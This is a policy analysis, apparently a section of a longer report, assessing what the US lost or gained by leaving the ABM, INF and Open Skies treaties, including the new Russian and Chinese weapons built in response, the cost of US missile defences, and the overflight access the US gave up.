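No government imposed sanctions on the United States for leaving the ABM Treaty in June 2002, so any harm to it had to come from the weapons that rivals built in response and the cost of the defences that the treaty had prevented. In March 2018 President Putin unveiled several new nuclear weapons and presented them as Russia's answer to the American exit, although Soviet engineers had started work on one of them in 1987, 15 years before the United States left.

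### Why the treaty limited defences

A nuclear-armed state deters attack by its power to retaliate: enough of its warheads must survive a first strike and reach the attacker. Missile defences reduce the number that would arrive. Suppose a state wants R warheads to arrive, expects a share s of its arsenal to survive, and thinks the attacker could intercept I warheads. It then needs an arsenal of

**N = (R + I) / s**

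In an invented example, a state wants 200 warheads (R = 200) to get through in retaliation and expects a fifth of its arsenal (s = 0.2) to survive a first strike, so it needs 1,000 warheads. If the attacker can intercept 100 of the survivors, the state needs 1,500. Each additional warhead the attacker can intercept gives the state a reason to add five, and the attacker may then build more missiles to destroy them. A cap on both sides' defences removes that reason.

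Dodge (2020), in *Missile Defense Reckoning is Coming*, quotes Robert McNamara and Henry Kissinger on missile defence and argues that events refuted both. In the 1960s McNamara was certain that the Soviet Union would act to offset a heavy American defence system. Kissinger told a Senate committee in 1972 that the treaty "reduces the incentive for continuing deployment of offensive systems". The Soviet stockpile grew from about 15,000 warheads in 1972 to more than 40,000 in the mid-1980s, while the American one declined from about 28,000.

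These totals include short-range weapons that could not reach the United States, so they overstate the failure. The formula also includes other reasons to build. In the 1970s both countries put several warheads on each missile, which lowered the share of the other's arsenal likely to survive, so N would have risen even without defences. Dodge cites a senior Soviet military official who thought the treaty had allowed Moscow a larger offensive arsenal than it would otherwise have had. A likely reason is that the Soviet Union saved money on defences and could spend it on missiles. At the least, capping defences was not enough to restrain Soviet missiles.

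### The Moscow Treaty and START II

Russia reacted mildly at first. In December 2001 Putin said that the American decision "does not pose a threat to the national security of the Russian Federation". *Russia’s Latest Weapons Have Left Strategic Stability on the Brink of Collapse* (Starchak, 2026) reports that he was already warning that Russia would develop nuclear weapons that do not follow a ballistic path. The two statements are compatible because Russia had thousands of warheads and the United States had no working defence against them, so Putin did not need to act immediately.

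On 24 May 2002, three weeks before the exit took effect, the American and Russian presidents signed the Moscow Treaty. Each country agreed to cut its deployed strategic (long-range) warheads to between 1,700 and 2,200 by the end of 2012. As Dodge points out, this disproved critics' prediction that the exit would prevent any such agreement. But the treaty had no inspections of its own and did not require either side to destroy any warheads. Russia was also struggling to pay for its Soviet arsenal and would probably have made cuts without the treaty.

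The exit ended what chance remained for START II, a more demanding treaty that George H. W. Bush and Boris Yeltsin had signed in January 1993. It would have banned land-based missiles with more than one warhead, including the heavy Russian missiles that American planners feared most. It never entered into force. Russia's parliament approved it in April 2000 on condition that the United States kept to the ABM Treaty, and the US Senate never approved the related agreements that Russia also required. On 14 June 2002, the day after the American exit took effect, Russia announced that it no longer considered itself bound by START II.

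*Russian nuclear weapons, 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026) reports that Russia has about 207 Yars missiles, each able to carry up to three warheads. START II would have allowed one warhead per missile, or 207 in total instead of up to 621. This counts as a loss to the United States only if START II would have taken effect had the United States stayed in the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, and by 2002 START II had already gone nine years without taking effect. Even under START II, Russia could have put more of its permitted warheads on submarines.

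### The dates of four Russian weapons

| Weapon | Origin | First known test | Status in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avangard, a hypersonic glider | 1987, as Albatros | 1990 | About 12 in service |
| Sarmat, a heavy missile | Around 2010 | 2022 | Two successful tests; one missile possibly in its silo |
| Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo | Soviet idea, revived in the 2010s | 2018 | Not operational in March |
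| Burevestnik, a nuclear-powered cruise missile | Soviet idea, revived in the 2010s | By 2016 | Base unfinished in March |

Avangard is a glider that a ballistic missile lifts to about 100 km. It then glides through the atmosphere, manoeuvring so that defenders cannot easily predict where it will land. Acton (2021), in *The U.S. Exit From the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty*, dates the glider's first test to about 2004, two years after the exit, and takes this as support for Putin's account.

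The Albatros glider project began before the United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. Podvig, in *Did Star Wars Help End the Cold War?*, traced it through the papers of Vitalii Kataev, a Soviet official who advised on the defence industry. The Soviet Union added Albatros to its missile programme in 1987 as one way to defeat the Strategic Defense Initiative, the missile defence programme President Reagan announced in 1983. Engineers flew the glider twice in 1990, but the collapse of the Soviet Union interrupted the tests. Russia flew it again in February 2004 and presented it as a response to new American defence plans.

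Accounts differ on when Russia resumed work. Dvorkin (2016), in *Hypersonic Threats*, reports tests in 1991–92 and 2001. According to *Avangard*, a profile by the Washington think tank CSIS, a Russian manufacturer reportedly revived the project in the mid-1990s. If either account is right, Russia had resumed work before the United States left the treaty. Kofman (2020), in *Beyond the Hype of Russia’s Hypersonic Weapons*, argues that Russia began to invest seriously only in 2004, because it feared that the United States might one day make missile defence work.

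Podvig's documents also contain the best evidence that the treaty had restrained Soviet countermeasures. Moscow meant to use its 1987 contingency plans only if talks on reducing offensive weapons failed or the United States left the ABM Treaty. It also had a practical reason to wait, since the next generation of missiles was not due until the mid-1990s. Some of the work went ahead anyway. The missile half of Albatros became the Topol-M, which Russia first deployed in 1997, while the treaty was still in force. Dvorkin notes that the Topol-M flies lower to avoid SDI's space-based interceptors, which somewhat reduces its range and payload.

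Russian officials announced the first two operational Avangard gliders at the end of 2019, more than seventeen years after the United States left the treaty. With the annual discount factor of 0.9 used earlier, harm that arrives so late counts for about a sixth as much as immediate harm. By 2026 Russia had 12 active missiles of the type that carries the glider, according to *Russia Tests New Heavy Missile* (Liang, 2026). Kofman thinks the glider has minimal effect on the nuclear balance, because the United States cannot stop Russia's ordinary missiles either. Extra decoys and missiles better able to survive a first strike would have protected the arsenal more cheaply.

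Sarmat is a silo-based missile that can carry up to ten warheads. It replaces the Voevoda, which the Soviet Union deployed from 1988. Russia could no longer fully maintain the Voevoda after it broke with the Ukrainian design bureau in 2014. The EU Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Consortium's *Launches updates* describes Sarmat mainly as a way for Russia to preserve its fleet of heavy missiles, which can strike hardened targets such as American silos. Missile defence also influenced the design. Sarmat's engines finish burning sooner, which leaves interceptors less time to hit it while it climbs.

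Russia would therefore have wanted a successor to the Voevoda whatever the United States did about missile defences. Only START II would have ruled one out, and it never took effect.

Russia had planned to introduce the Sarmat missile in 2018, but its first flight test, which succeeded, came in April 2022. Another test probably failed in February 2023, a failure in September 2024 badly damaged the test silo, and a further attempt failed in November 2025. The second success came on 12 May 2026. By comparison, the Voevoda had 20 successful tests before deployment, according to Russian figures cited in Arms Control Today's *Sarmat Failure Casts Doubt on Russian Heavy ICBM*.

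Russia may be deploying the missile despite this record. Shoaib (2026), in *Satellite photos reveal Russia's "Satan II" nuke may have entered service*, reports that the International Institute for Strategic Studies analyzed satellite images of a silo at Uzhur in Siberia. In June 2026 a loading vehicle and a crane stood beside the silo. The vehicle's raised platform was empty, which suggests that crews had already lowered a missile into the silo, but the images do not show the missile.

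Poseidon and Burevestnik can carry nuclear warheads over intercontinental distances on paths that American defences against ballistic missiles do not cover. Starchak traces them to Soviet ideas that Russia revived after Putin returned to the presidency in 2012, motivated by fear of both American missile defence and American precision-guided conventional missiles, which Russia could not match. The United States might use those missiles to destroy much of Russia's arsenal and then intercept the rest. In the formula, precision weapons lower s while defences raise I. The ABM Treaty limited only defences, so it would not have addressed Russia's fear of precision weapons.

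Burevestnik has the worse test record. The Insider's *Missing the mark* cites American estimates of only two partial successes in at least 13 tests between 2016 and 2019. In August 2019 an accident linked to the missile killed seven people. In October 2025 Russia's chief of the general staff reported a 15-hour flight of 14,000 km, and Norwegian intelligence confirmed a launch. Kristensen and colleagues found that Russia had finished only four of nine suspected launcher garages at the probable base by March 2026. In August Russia sent both of its missile-tracking aircraft to the Arctic archipelago of Novaya Zemlya, a possible sign of another test, according to The Insider's *Russia is preparing another test of its “flying Chornobyl” Burevestnik cruise missile* (2026).

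Russia also tested Poseidon in October 2025. Putin said it left its submarine and ran on its own reactor for "a certain period of time". Russia's navy has had one submarine able to carry it since 2022 and launched another in November 2025.

### China

China never belonged to the ABM Treaty, so the American withdrawal lifted no limits on it. The missile defences the United States then built may still have worried China more than they worried Russia, because China's arsenal was much smaller. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a state has 50 single-warhead missiles that can reach the United States and that 10 would survive a first strike. If the United States fired four interceptors at each, its 44 deployed interceptors could engage all 10. Kristensen and colleagues estimate that Russia has 1,796 deployed strategic warheads. If a fifth survived, about 360 would remain, and the 44 interceptors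 could engage 11 of them.

Acton lists several Chinese steps that fit this concern. China has put multiple warheads on some of its missiles, and in the summer of 2021 it twice tested an orbital weapon that can release a hypersonic glider. A year earlier, the American general responsible for defending North America had concluded that China wanted the weapons that survived a first strike against it to be able to penetrate American defences.

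The growth in China's warhead numbers is harder to attribute to the exit. The Pentagon estimated China's stockpile in the low 200s in 2020 and at more than 600 in 2024. By the formula, if a fifth of its arsenal survives, a state needs 55 extra warheads to offset 11 interceptions, and 220 if all 44 interceptors each stop a warhead. China added around 400, most of them nearly twenty years after the exit. It may have been preparing for much larger American defences, but it also had other reasons to build warheads, including its growing rivalry with the United States.

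Both China and Russia also object to American missile defence. Liang reports that Putin and Xi Jinping repeated their concerns about it and about American space interceptors in a joint statement in May 2026.

### Did the exit cause an arms race?

Acton calls the withdrawal an "epic mistake" that fuelled arms races with Russia and later China while producing a poor defence. Dodge argues that states arm for many reasons of their own and that American restraint has not stopped them.

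Acton's argument is hard to reconcile with the history of Avangard. The Soviet Union began the project in response to an American research programme while both countries were still in the treaty, so the exit may have revived it but did not start it. The argument is also hard to reconcile with the Moscow Treaty and the fall in Russia's deployed warheads, which stood at 1,549 in September 2022 under the rules of New START, the treaty that replaced the Moscow ceilings. If the exit set off an arms race, it did not lead Russia to add long-range warheads.

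Soviet documents count against Dodge's argument. Soviet planners designed a glider to get past SDI and kept countermeasures ready in case the United States left the treaty, which they would have had no reason to do if American defences had mattered little to them. Dodge also maintains that SDI did not prevent arms control. At the Reykjavik summit in October 1986, however, the Soviet Union offered far-reaching cuts in offensive weapons and withdrew the offer when Reagan refused to limit the programme. It dropped its objections a year later, after its own experts had persuaded it that cheap countermeasures would work. Dodge credits SDI with pushing the Soviet Union towards reform and collapse, but Podvig found that few of the Soviet counter-programmes were new and that they probably put no measurable strain on the economy.

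This evidence suggests that American defences have affected the kinds of weapons Russia builds more than the number. Kristensen and colleagues give several motives for Russia's nuclear modernisation: parity with the United States, national prestige, weakness in conventional forces and a long-held fear of American missile defence. The American exit from the treaty aggravated only the fear of missile defence.

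The greater harm to the United States may be in negotiations. According to Starchak, the Kremlin decided in 2015 that it could not reduce its nuclear arsenal further because of American missile defence and precision weapons. Foreign minister Sergey Lavrov later said that Russia would discuss limits on its new weapons only together with the American programmes that had led to them. Starchak suspects that Putin would find an excuse to avoid serious talks anyway. But the end of the ABM Treaty gave Russia a better excuse, and the United States has less to offer in return if it will not limit its defences.

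### What the United States paid for its defences

Acton estimates that the United States spent tens of billions of dollars on defending its homeland against missiles between 2001 and 2021. The resulting system has 44 interceptors in Alaska and California. It had succeeded in 11 of 19 tests by December 2021, and in 12 of 20 after another success in December 2023.

On the earlier figures, an interceptor has a 58 per cent chance of a hit. If four shots at one warhead were independent, all would miss about 3 per cent of the time. The real risk is higher, because a decoy that fooled one interceptor might well fool the others. The tests were also easier than war would be. Acton points out that none had used a target as fast as a North Korean missile aimed at the mainland United States, several long-range missiles at once, or, apparently, any realistic decoys. The only test at night failed.

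Dodge defends the system as protection against a few simple missiles from North Korea or Iran, arguing that it would cost far less than a successful attack. That standard is reasonable, and a defence with even moderate odds of success could be worth having. But the system has to be compared with what the United States could have built without leaving the treaty.

The treaty originally allowed each country two sites, and from 1974 only one, with up to 100 interceptors. The Soviet Union chose Moscow, which Russia still defends with nuclear-armed interceptors. The United States chose the missile silos in North Dakota and operated its site there for only about four months, from October 1975 to February 1976. Acton argues that 100 interceptors in North Dakota would have protected the country about as well as the 44 it later built elsewhere.

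This probably understates what the exit allowed. The treaty banned any defence of a country's whole territory, so the United States would have needed Russia's agreement to use the North Dakota site that way, and the Clinton administration had tried and failed to get Russia to relax the treaty. The site would also have been badly placed to protect Hawaii. But Acton's point about numbers still holds, since American plans to add 20 improved interceptors in Alaska would bring the total to 64. In 2021 the Pentagon's cost office estimated that developing, buying and operating 31 of the new model, including 10 for testing, would cost nearly $18 billion.

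The exit matters much more for what the United States wants to build next. In January 2025 President Trump ordered work on the shield now called Golden Dome, which would defend against Russian and Chinese missiles as well as North Korean ones. Earlier administrations had said they would not seek defences that undermined Russia's or China's nuclear deterrent. The plan includes interceptors in orbit, which the ABM Treaty barred the United States and the Soviet Union from developing, testing or deploying.

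In May 2025 Trump put the cost of Golden Dome at $175 billion. The Congressional Budget Office estimated that month that the space-based interceptors alone would cost between $161 billion and $542 billion over twenty years, for a system able to stop only one or two missiles from a country such as North Korea. Missiles with a short boost phase, like Sarmat, would raise the cost further, because each interceptor would have less time to reach its target and the United States would need more of them in orbit.

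## Missile deployments after the end of the INF Treaty

When the INF Treaty ended on 2 August 2019, the United States could again build land-based missiles of a kind it had destroyed by 1991. According to American officials, Russia already had one such missile type in service. The harm that the exit did to the United States and its allies therefore depends on which of Russia's current missiles it would have built even if the United States had stayed in the treaty.

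### The ban and the 9M729

The treaty banned nuclear and conventional ground-launched ballistic and cruise missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km. The two countries had to destroy their missiles and launchers, and could not produce, test or deploy new ones. They finished destroying them by June 1991, according to Meduza's *Russia has abandoned its intermediate-range missile moratorium* (2025), and inspections continued until 2001. The treaty did not cover missiles fired from ships or aircraft, so both countries kept cruise missiles of similar range at sea.

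Land-based missiles of this range worry governments because some can reach their targets within minutes. The Associated Press article *Russia will no longer abide by self-imposed moratorium on intermediate-range missiles* (2025) notes that leaders would have no time to check a warning, so a false alarm could start a nuclear war.

The United States accused Russia of breaching the treaty with the 9M729, a cruise missile that belongs to the mobile Iskander-K system and has a claimed range of up to 2,350 km. Russia said that it complied with the treaty and accused the United States of breaking it with Aegis Ashore, a missile defence system in Romania and Poland. Russia said the system's launchers could also fire cruise missiles.

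That accusation had some basis. Aegis Ashore uses a land-based version of the Navy's standard Mk 41 launcher, which the US Army later adapted to fire Tomahawk cruise missiles from trucks. This shows that such a launcher can fire Tomahawks from land, but not that the United States ever equipped the ones in Romania and Poland to attack.

Russia had deployed the 9M729 missile before the treaty ended. The United States told its allies in 2019 that Russia had deployed four battalions (Liang 2025, *Russia Cancels Intermediate-Range Missile Moratorium*), and analysts at the Federation of American Scientists think Russia may since have formed a fifth. If both figures are right, the American exit can have led to at most one of the five battalions.

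### Russia's moratorium offer

After the United States left the treaty, Putin repeated his promise not to deploy missiles in the banned ranges in any region before the United States did, and invited it to join this moratorium. The United States and its allies refused almost at once. NATO's spokesperson, Oana Lungescu, said it was "not a real offer" unless Russia verifiably destroyed the 9M729 missile, according to CSIS's *What Trump’s Submarine Threat and Russia’s INF Exit Really Mean*.

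Russia never published the exact terms of its moratorium on deploying missiles that the INF Treaty had banned. Meduza concludes that the moratorium apparently left Russia free to produce and test them, and it gave other countries no inspection rights. Russia also gave up little. If it had already deployed such missiles, as the United States charged, it was breaking the moratorium from the start. If not, it may have had none ready to deploy.

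In October 2020 Putin offered inspections to show that there were no 9M729 missiles in Kaliningrad, the Russian territory between Poland and Lithuania, if Russia could inspect the Aegis Ashore sites in return. Inspections there would have tested one American suspicion, but the missile is mobile, and with a range of 2,350 km it could reach Berlin from near Moscow.

In December 2021 Russia proposed that neither it nor the United States deploy missiles of the kind the INF Treaty had banned outside its own territory, or anywhere on its own territory from which they could hit the other. The United States would have had to keep its missiles out of Europe and Asia, while Russia could have kept its own in western Russia, within range of most of Europe but not of the United States. Russia would, however, have had to keep its missiles out of Belarus.

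The United States replied in January 2022 that it was willing to discuss limits on these missiles. It broke off the talks after Russia invaded Ukraine in February.

### American launchers in Asia

On 18 August 2019, sixteen days after the INF Treaty ended, the United States fired a Tomahawk missile from a ground launcher in California, and it flew more than 500 km. The Air Force had kept a ground-launched version of the missile in Europe in the 1980s, until the treaty banned it.

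The US Army's new launcher, Typhon, fires Tomahawks with a range of about 1,600 km and SM-6 missiles, which can hit aircraft and surface targets. The Army took it to the Philippines for exercises in April 2024 and left it there. In February 2026 the United States agreed to send more launchers to the country despite Chinese objections (Gomez 2026, *US to send more missile launchers to the Philippines despite China’s alarm*).

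The U.S. Army deployed its Typhon missile system to an American air station at Iwakuni, Japan, in September 2025. In June 2026 it moved the system to Kanoya, Typhon's first deployment at a Japanese military base, according to The Insider's *Russia demands removal of U.S. Typhon missile systems from Japan* (2026). Neither military has disclosed the number of launchers. From southern Japan, Typhon's Tomahawk missiles could reach targets along much of China's eastern coast.

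Japan's defence minister said the United States had promised that the deployment was not permanent. But after the exercises ended in September, the local defence bureau said the Army would store the system indefinitely at Kadena Air Base on Okinawa. The mayor of the town of Kadena called this "totally unacceptable" (DeCamp 2026, *Okinawa Town Strongly Protests Deployment of US Typhon Missile Launcher*). Russia formally protested to Japan on 3 September.

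The Army has also sent Typhon and Dark Eagle to Australia. Dark Eagle is a hypersonic missile with a reported range of about 2,800 km, and its deployment there in July 2025 was its first abroad. It carries a glider, so it is debatable whether the treaty's ban on ballistic and cruise missiles would have covered it. The treaty had also affected the design of the shorter-range Precision Strike Missile. Its engineers set a maximum range of 499 km, one kilometre below the banned range, and the Army tested it beyond that distance in October 2021.

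### The missiles meant for Germany

The American exit has led to few new missile deployments in Europe. In September 2023 the US Navy took a containerised version of the Mk 41 launcher to the Danish island of Bornholm for an exercise. In July 2024 the Biden administration announced that it would station an Army unit with Typhon in Germany, as a stopgap until European countries developed their own long-range missiles.

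The Trump administration effectively shelved the plan in the spring of 2026, when it moved to withdraw thousands of troops from Germany. German defence minister Boris Pistorius said the decision "tears this capability gap open again" (Höller 2026, *German defense minister laments long-range strike 'gap' caused by planned US drawdown*). ntv's *Streichen USA "Tomahawks" für Deutschland aus Rücksicht auf Moskau?* (2026) relays a report that Pentagon officials worried the missiles would provoke Russia.

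In July Chancellor Friedrich Merz said Germany would buy Tomahawks and station them on its own soil. Germany and the United States signed a letter of intent that also covered Typhon launchers, according to Reuters' *Germany to buy US Tomahawks in shift toward own long-range capability* (2026). Germany's own Taurus cruise missile has a range of only about 500 km. But the first German Tomahawk may not arrive until 2031, two years later than expected and twelve years after the treaty ended, according to internal documents cited in Großwald's *Pistorius and Hegseth Sign a Statement of Intent on US Arms Production* (2026).

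### Oreshnik and the end of the moratorium

In November 2024 Russia fired a new ballistic missile, the Oreshnik, at a factory in the Ukrainian city of Dnipro. It carried 36 inert metal darts instead of warheads. Lewis (2025), in *Possible Oreshnik Deployment in Belarus*, puts its range at about 3,500 km and says it can carry up to six nuclear warheads. Russia fired the missile at Ukraine again in January 2026 and on 24 May, when it hit Bila Tserkva, south of Kyiv (Mukhina 2026, *Russia has fired its Oreshnik with six warheads at Ukraine three times*).

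Russia announced on 4 August 2025 that it would no longer observe its moratorium. The Foreign Ministry cited Typhon's visits to the Philippines and Australia, the exercise on Bornholm and the American plan to deploy missiles in Germany. CSIS notes that most of these complaints were at least a year old. Three days before the announcement, Putin had said that the first mass-produced Oreshnik was with the troops and that specialists had chosen a site for the missile in Belarus. Meduza attributes the timing to the missile's readiness rather than to a new American step.

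Using satellite images, Lewis and two colleagues identified Krichev-6, a disused Soviet airfield five kilometres from the Russian border, as the likely base in Belarus. Crews began clearing a lumber mill from the site between 4 and 14 August 2025 and later rebuilt its rail terminal in the style of Russia's long-range missile bases. Work on this scale within ten days of the announcement suggests that Russia had made its plans beforehand.

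Belarus's president, Alexander Lukashenko, said in December 2025 that Russia's Oreshnik missiles had arrived in Belarus, but not how many. The Jamestown Foundation, an American think tank, estimated that up to ten launchers were there on temporary deployment, according to Belarus Partisan's *Oreshnik Missile in Belarus* (2026). Russian state media claimed that the missile could reach an air base in Poland in 11 minutes. In September 2026 Ukraine's military intelligence chief said that units of a Russian brigade equipped with Oreshnik were in Belarus, according to Murdoch's *Russia deploys missile brigade to Belarus as fears grow over new threat* (2026).

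The United States dropped its plan for Germany in 2026, but Russia didn't withdraw its missiles from Belarus in response. That November the Belarusian foreign minister gave another reason for hosting them, the militarisation of EU countries, according to Lenta.ru's *Размещение «Орешника» в Белоруссии* (2026).

### Which weapons depended on the exit

| Weapon | Before August 2019 | Since then |
|---|---|---|
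| 9M729 (Russia) | Four battalions in service, by the American account | Possibly a fifth battalion |
| Oreshnik (Russia) | Flight tests of the RS-26, its parent missile | Three strikes on Ukraine; in Belarus from December 2025 |
| Typhon with Tomahawk (US) | Missile in service on ships, with no land launcher | Philippines from April 2024; Japan in September 2025 and from June 2026 |
| Precision Strike Missile (US) | In development, with a 499 km maximum | Tested beyond 499 km in October 2021 |
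| Dark Eagle (US) | In development | Australia, July 2025 |

The US Typhon launcher is the deployment most clearly resulting from the withdrawal, because the United States could not lawfully have built a land-based launcher for Tomahawks while the treaty was in force. The withdrawal had the least to do with Russia's 9M729 missile.

The American government says that Russia developed Oreshnik from the RS-26, which it tested in the first half of the 2010s. Russia classed the RS-26 as an intercontinental missile, which put it outside the INF Treaty. Russia could therefore have continued its development while still a member, but it could not have openly deployed a missile with a range of 3,500 km. In the years between the end of the treaty and the first Oreshnik strike, Russia went to war with Ukraine. Russian engineers may have welcomed the end of the legal limit, but the war gave them a more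 pressing reason to finish the missile.

### Who gained

Supporters of the exit used the argument that the Maryland pollsters had presented to respondents in 2019, that Russia was cheating and China was free to build missiles the treaty banned. In their view, the United States gave up a limit that its rivals did not observe and gained new options in Asia.

The record supports the argument about Russia better than the one about China. Typhon launchers on allied soil threaten targets in China, but American ships could already strike those targets. A US Navy destroyer fired a Tomahawk in combat as recently as March 2026. Land launchers are still useful because they free ships for other work, are easy to move and hide, and show allies that American forces will stay. But the United States can use them only where a host government agrees, and Japan still describes the deployment as temporary.

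The Typhon launchers do little to shorten warning times. A Tomahawk flies at about 880 km an hour, so it would take nearly two hours to cover 1,600 km. Dark Eagle would arrive much sooner, but the United States has deployed it abroad only in small numbers. The fear of surprise attack that led to the treaty therefore applies more to Oreshnik than to most of the missiles the United States has deployed.

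The argument that Europe became less safe is that since 2019 Russia has deployed a ballistic missile in Belarus, the Oreshnik, that can reach most of the continent within minutes, while the American missiles meant to balance it never arrived. NATO's governments publicly backed the American withdrawal but now bear most of the military consequences. The Oreshnik cannot reach the American mainland from Belarus, so the rivals' reaction, A in the earlier formula, is small for the United States itself. It grows only if allies demand more American protection or if missiles in Europe limit what the United States is willing to do there.

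Russia could already hit Europe with other weapons, which limits how much the end of the moratorium matters. The 9M729 was in service, and CSIS notes that Russia has used the air-launched Kinzhal ballistic missile, which the treaty did not cover, throughout the war in Ukraine. Yury Fedorov, a Russian military analyst, told the Moscow Times that the end of the moratorium could mark the start of a new missile crisis in Europe. Boris Bondarev, a former Russian diplomat, told the paper that nothing fundamental had changed for the general public, because Russia had been making nuclear threats for years (Tenisheva 2025, *New Missile Crisis or No Real Change?*).

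The INF Treaty may have limited Russia even while Russia was breaking it. Russia denied that its 9M729 missile violated the treaty, and a government that has to deny a missile cannot parade it, base it in a neighbouring country or fire it at a city on camera. Russia has since done the last two with Oreshnik, though it may not have paraded it. However, Russia suspended New START in 2023, during the war, and would have had the same reasons to abandon the INF Treaty. If it had, Europe would face much the same missiles today, and the American exit would have hastened their deployment by a few years at most.

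### Whether Russia's offer was worth testing

Pavel Podvig, who has researched Soviet missile programmes, told the Moscow Times that the United States should have negotiated over the moratorium even after leaving the treaty. He thought the war in Ukraine might have been averted if the United States had engaged seriously with the October 2020 proposal, for example by forming negotiating teams at the 2021 summit between Biden and Putin.

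Dara Massicot of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace blames Russia, which built the 9M729, fired Oreshnik over a distance the treaty had once regulated, put nuclear weapons in Belarus, and then "reframes and blames the West". Andrey Baklitskiy, an arms control expert, does not dispute that Russia was building missiles, but says everyone was. He regards the moratorium as an invitation to talks that never took place, and says Russia rarely makes a concrete arms control proposal that it is willing to discuss.

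Massicot and Baklitskiy disagree partly because they judge Russia's offer by different standards. Massicot looks at Russia's record, by which the refusal was reasonable, since a promise from a government already breaking a treaty meant little without inspections. Baklitskiy considers what talks might have produced. The October 2020 version of the offer included inspections, and accepting them would have required little of the United States beyond showing Russian officials the launchers in Romania and Poland. If Russia had then refused to let inspectors into Kaliningrad, the United States would have had stronger evidence of bad faith.

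Podvig's claim about the war is much harder to support. Russia's demands in December 2021 went far beyond missiles and included a halt to NATO's enlargement. An agreement on Kaliningrad and Aegis Ashore would have settled none of those broader demands. It might have kept Oreshnik out of Belarus, but only if Russia had honoured it through the war.

Nikolai Sokov, a former Soviet and Russian arms control negotiator, thought the 2025 announcement was unnecessary because the strike on Dnipro had already shown that Russia no longer observed the moratorium. Baklitskiy said at the time that the offer apparently no longer stood and that governments were in a mood "to build, not to talk". Trump, Putin and Xi met to discuss nuclear arms in November 2026, but *Trump, Putin and Xi end historic nuclear summit with no major deal* (Lotz 2026) reported no immediate breakthrough.

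## Overflights and data lost with Open Skies and New START

After a treaty ends, rivals need years to build new missiles and may decide not to. A state that leaves a treaty with inspections or overflights loses its own access on the day it leaves, whatever anyone else does. The earlier model of the decision left this cost out. Let L be the yearly value of the information that a state can no longer collect and cannot replace from satellites, allies or commercial images. Leaving then pays when

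**g > L + (1−d)S + dᵏ(qV + A)**

where the other terms keep their earlier meanings: the gain from being free of the treaty on the left, and the one-off penalty, the lost cooperation and the rivals' reactions on the right. L starts at once, so the delay k does not reduce it. With the invented values used before and a three-year delay, a state gained by leaving if its freedom was worth more than about 6.8 a year. If the lost information is worth 2 a year, the threshold rises to about 8.8.

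### How an Open Skies flight works

President Eisenhower proposed in 1955 that the United States and the Soviet Union let each other's aircraft photograph their territory, and Moscow rejected the idea as a cover for spying. George H. W. Bush revived it in 1989. The resulting treaty took effect in 2002 and was meant to reassure its members that nobody was preparing a surprise attack.

According to the Arms Control Association's *The Open Skies Treaty at a Glance*, the observing country announces its arrival at least 72 hours ahead. The host has 24 hours to reply and say whether the visitors may use their own aircraft or must take one it supplies. The visitors hand over their flight plan at least 24 hours before take-off. The host can ask for changes only for safety or logistical reasons and cannot declare any territory off limits. The visitors must finish within 96 hours of arriving.

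The Open Skies treaty limits the cameras to a resolution just good enough to tell a tank from a truck, and the host country's experts examine the aircraft beforehand. It also permits infrared and radar sensors, but by 2021 members were using only ordinary and video cameras, according to Graef's *The withdrawal of Russia from the Treaty on Open Skies*. The host gets a copy of every image. The other members get a report of the flight and can buy the images, so Estonia could get pictures that an American crew had taken over Russia.

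Each member must accept a quota of flights, based roughly on its size, and may not make more flights than that itself. The quota was 42 a year for the United States, 42 for Russia and Belarus together, and two for Portugal. No country could use more than half of another's quota, so the United States could make at most 21 flights a year over Russia and Belarus. It made 12 over Russia in 2009.

Russia's Foreign Ministry counted 449 flights over Russia in all. *Open Skies Treaty* (Bell and Wier, 2019) gives more than 500 by the United States and its allies, possibly because it includes flights over Belarus. It also reports that the United States flew over Russia nearly three times as often as Russia flew over the United States. Flight records compiled by Graef and Moritz Kütt, described in Nuclear Watch New Mexico's *What the United States loses by quitting the Open Skies treaty*, show that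 about 94 per cent of the roughly 1,500 flights between 2002 and 2019 went over European states, including Russia, which leaves only about 90 for North America.

Russia flew over Europe much more often. NATO members do not fly over one another, so Russia and Belarus probably made most of the flights over NATO territory. Their quota would have allowed them at most about 800 flights over all other treaty members between 2002 and 2020.

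### What the United States and Russia gave up

When the United States left Open Skies in November 2020, it lost the right to fly over Russia, but it had already been struggling to use that right. Its two observation aircraft dated from the 1960s. During a mission in 2016, an equipment failure and then a cabin fire forced two unplanned landings. In 2017 the United States could not complete about a third of its scheduled flights over Russia. Congress had set aside nearly $150 million for two replacement aircraft, which the Air Force no longer needed after the exit, and that saving should be counted against the loss.

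In April 2021 the Air Force confirmed that it would send the old aircraft to storage in Arizona. This made the withdrawal harder to reverse, because rejoining would have required new aircraft as well as either a two-thirds vote in the Senate or a disputed legal shortcut. The Biden administration told Russia in May 2021 that the United States would not rejoin.

The United States also lost access to the shared images. By early 2014 it and its allies had made more than ten flights over Ukraine and Russia that photographed Russian forces. European governments could share these pictures without waiting for declassification. In December 2018, after Russia attacked Ukrainian ships near the Sea of Azov, the United States and Ukraine used another flight to take pictures they could publish. Bell and Wier argue that such images persuade better than American satellite pictures, because all sides accept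 them as genuine and many people still remember the false American claims about Iraq.

Russia had already lost the right to fly over the United States when the Americans left Open Skies. Its own exit in December 2021 ended its right to fly over Europe and Canada, including the American bases in Europe. Russia had stopped its flights about a year earlier, and its quarantine rules for foreign inspectors had made flights over Russia almost impossible. It complained that NATO members would pass images of its territory to Washington, and its departure ended the flights that produced them.

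The remaining 32 members could no longer fly over Russia, the country they most wanted to observe. Nearly a third of all flights had gone over Russia and Belarus, and Canada had made more than half of its flights there. Belarus stayed in the treaty but had no aircraft, and it neither made nor received flights in 2022. According to Graef, only eight members had certified aircraft at the end of 2021. Bulgaria had stopped using its own, and Canada and France shared a single set of sensors. Sweden, which had rented its aircraft to other members, decided to stop doing so. The same governments had lost another source of information in 2007, when Russia suspended the CFE Treaty and its inspections.

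### Did satellites make the flights redundant?

When the United States signed the Open Skies Treaty, most analysts agreed that it would provide little that American satellites could not (Congressional Research Service, 2019). The Carnegie Endowment (2021) also judged that Open Skies images would add little to what those satellites already showed. On this view, the United States gave up almost nothing by withdrawing in 2020.

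Bell and Wier reply that an aircraft can choose its route and double back, while a satellite keeps to its orbit. They add that a country knows three or four days ahead when a satellite will pass, but gets only 24 hours' notice of a treaty flight. This second advantage is limited, because the 24 hours' notice covers only the route. The host knows at least three days before the visitors land that they are coming, which is enough time to hide what can be moved. Ordinary cameras also cannot see through cloud.

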